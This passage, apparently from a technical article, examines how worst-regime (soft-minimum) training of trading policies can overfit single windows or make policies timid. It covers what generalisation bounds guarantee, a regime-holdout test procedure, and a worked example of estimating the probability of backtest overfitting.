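A window that keeps most of the weight without improving may contain bad data or come from a regime that no policy could win. Test results that fluctuate while the training loss falls smoothly can also signal bad data. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy between training passes was 11.5 points under CVaR and 0.7 under average-loss training. Random errors that change from one example to the next do less harm, as in RVPO's test with a noisy judge.

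### Fitting the single worst window

At a low temperature, most of the adversary's weight can fall on one window, and the policy may overfit to those few weeks. If a policy combines ten signals with no predictive value, choosing the best combination after the fact gives an annualised Sharpe ratio of roughly √(252 × 10/n) over n days. The ratio is about 0.8 over 64 quarters but about 6 over a single quarter. A policy can therefore appear to improve in its worst window without learning anything useful.

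Once the policy has fitted the worst window, another window becomes the worst and the process repeats, so the log shows the worst window changing rapidly. Each window's score jumps when its weight is high and falls back later, and scores on held-out windows from similar conditions do not improve. With corrupt data, the same window usually stays the worst.

Fodeh and colleagues' experiments suggest two remedies, smoothing the group losses and capping the weight of hard groups. Removing the smoothing from their method on the 3-billion-parameter model cut the gain in the main score from 1.13 points to 0.07. Removing the cap left the score 0.55 points below that of ordinary training. A trading program could likewise average each window's score over several recent updates and cap any window's weight. But smoothing does not remove the luck in a historical quarter. Reducing the effect of that luck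 requires a higher τ, more weight on the average, or more windows from similar conditions.

A useful check is to delete the window with the highest weight and retrain. If the policy's positions change a lot but its results on other bad windows don't, it had probably learned details of the deleted window that do not recur.

### Policies that become timid

A policy can also raise its worst score by doing less. Suppose the four example scores are profits, and the policy can trade at any fraction of its full size, which scales every score by that fraction. The mean is highest at full size, but the soft minimum is highest at a fraction of about 0.52τ. The policy therefore trades at roughly half size when τ = 1 and a tenth when τ = 0.2. As τ approaches zero, so does the fraction, because any trading loses money in the worst regime.

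A Sharpe ratio largely prevents this kind of caution, because it barely depends on position size. The policy can still become cautious in other ways, for example by staying close to a passive portfolio. But a soft minimum does not always make a policy more cautious. In DeePM, it made the network trade more often.

Image classifiers show a similar tradeoff. On CelebA, CVaR training raised worst-group accuracy from 53.9% to 66.4% but lowered average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that Group DRO corrected more examples from small groups but made the model less confident, and sometimes less accurate on large groups. Group DRO often needed several hundred passes through the data, whereas ordinary training usually converged in fewer than 300.

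When a policy turns timid, its scores across regimes become more equal because the good ones fall. Recording average return, position size and trading frequency alongside the soft minimum helps detect this. Possible remedies are giving the average more weight in the objective, penalizing inactivity, or scoring the policy on regret.

The smallest CelebA group in the DORO study makes up about 0.8% of the data, so a CVaR guarantee for that group would require training on the worst 0.8%. With trimming, however, worst-group accuracy was highest when the model trained on the worst 25%, which also suggests using a milder objective than the guarantee requires.

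### What generalisation theory guarantees

A generalisation bound limits how far results on new data can differ from results in training. Súkeník and Lampert (2022), in *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*, derive one for the tilted loss over groups. In terms of scores, the argument has three steps:

1. Suppose that, for every policy under consideration, each window's measured score is within C of its true score.
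2. The soft minimum never falls when a score rises, and it rises by exactly C when every score rises by C.
3. The measured soft minimum must therefore be within C of the true one.

The guarantee holds for all temperatures at once because the third step does not depend on τ, so a developer can try any number of temperatures without weakening it. Súkeník and Lampert note that guarantees for a candidate chosen on validation data do weaken as the number of candidates grows.

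The bound is loose when C is large. To be 95% confident that all 64 quarterly Sharpe ratios are close to their true values, we need a margin of about 3.4 standard errors, so C is about 6.7 for a single policy fixed in advance, and larger if we search over many policies. The bound is more useful in a simulator, where extra runs can shrink C. It also assumes that new data come from the same windows, so it gives no guarantee for a new regime.

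Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, allow losses with no upper limit, which suits financial data better. However, their main bounds apply to a negative tilt, which plays down high losses. The exponential of the tilt times the loss then stays between 0 and 1, but with the positive tilt used in worst-regime training it has no upper limit, and its average may be infinite. Their bounds also concern how well the tilted loss estimates the ordinary average loss, not the loss in the worst regime.

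### A test procedure

Whether the gains carry over to new regimes must therefore be determined mostly by experiment, not theory. The following procedure separates the effect of the adversary from the effects of the network, the tuning and the market history.

1. **Hold out whole regimes.** Define the regimes before training, using outside information such as interest rates or known crises. Keep some regimes for choosing settings and others for the final test. Random days are not enough, because the policy would train on the rest of the same crisis. Leave a gap around each held-out period at least as long as the policy's longest look-back, so that its prices don't enter the training inputs. In a simulator, test masses or friction levels outside the training range.

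2. **Compare with simpler methods.** Train the same network on the overall average, then add the plain mean of the window scores, a comparison missing from the DeePM study. Include CVaR, early stopping and several strengths of regularisation. Give every method the same number of trials and the same rule for choosing among them. If a better-regularised average does as well in the held-out regimes, the soft minimum has added nothing.

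3. **Pair the results.** Compare two policies on the same days. To estimate the uncertainty, draw blocks of about a month at random from the test record, keep both policies' returns for each block together, and recompute the difference many times. If the soft-minimum policy wins in all of five held-out regimes, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 32, or about 3%. With four regimes it is 1 in 16, so even a clean sweep would be weak evidence.

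4. **Repeat with several seeds.** Seeds measure the randomness of training, not of the market. Suppose the test covers five years and the two policies' returns have a correlation of 0.9. The difference in their Sharpe ratios then has a standard error of about 0.20 from market luck alone. If the difference also varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.15, five seeds bring the total to 0.21 and fifty seeds to just over 0.20.

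5. **Log the adversarial weights.** Keep the weights from training, and compute the same weights for the held-out windows at the end. If the held-out weights concentrate on one regime while the training weights were nearly equal, the policy has a weakness that the adversary never saw.

6. **Report more than the objective.** Give the mean, the worst held-out regime and the soft minimum at one fixed temperature for every method. A method that improves the soft minimum only at the temperature used in its own training has shown little.

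Market histories rarely contain five distinct regimes with enough data on each. A developer can make fuller use of the data by holding out each regime in turn and retraining on the others. This tests whether a policy transfers between regimes, but it doesn't simulate trading the policy, because some training data will be later than the test data. A separate test in date order is still necessary.

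### Counting every configuration

Each temperature, window length, value of λ and network size that a developer tries is another chance to get a good validation result by luck. If 20 equally good configurations had independent results over a two-year validation period, the highest Sharpe ratio among them would exceed its true value by about 1.3 on average. Configurations of one model are usually similar, which makes this effect smaller. If their returns had a correlation of 0.9, the highest Sharpe ratio would exceed the group's average by about 0.4 on average, which is still larger than the gap between DeePM with and without the soft minimum.

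Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu proposed a way to measure this danger, the probability of backtest overfitting. It asks how often the configuration that looks best on one half of the record does no better than the median on the other half:

1. Collect the returns of every configuration tried, including the abandoned ones, over the same period.
2. Cut the period into an even number of blocks.
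3. Choose half the blocks, find the configuration with the best result on them, and note its rank on the remaining blocks.
4. Repeat for every possible choice of half the blocks. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of cases in which the winner ranks at or below the median on the other half.

Suppose a developer has tried four configurations, with these scores in four blocks of equal length. For simplicity, the score over two blocks is the average of their individual scores.

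| Configuration | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| D | −0.8 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

There are six ways to choose two blocks out of four.

| Blocks used to choose | Winner and score | Winner's score on the other blocks | Rank there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A, 2.00 | −0.75 | 4th |
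| 1 and 3 | B, 1.25 | 1.50 | 1st |
| 1 and 4 | B, 1.40 | 1.35 | 1st |
| 2 and 3 | B, 1.35 | 1.40 | 1st |
| 2 and 4 | B, 1.50 | 1.25 | 1st |
| 3 and 4 | D, 1.55 | −0.40 | 4th |

The winner falls below the median in two of the six splits, so the estimated probability of this is 33%. Configuration B is consistently good, but a developer who saw only the first two blocks would have chosen A, which did worst on the rest. A real test would use more blocks. Sixteen blocks give 12,870 splits, but these overlap heavily, so they are not independent experiments. If all the configurations were equally good and differed only by luck, this probability would be around 50%.

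A trained policy's returns must come from periods outside its training data, because a network that memorised the whole record would otherwise rank well on both halves and appear safe. The measure also evaluates the selection process rather than the chosen policy, so it can be low even when every configuration loses money. Because every split reuses the same history, the measure can't show how any configuration would perform in a regime missing from that history.
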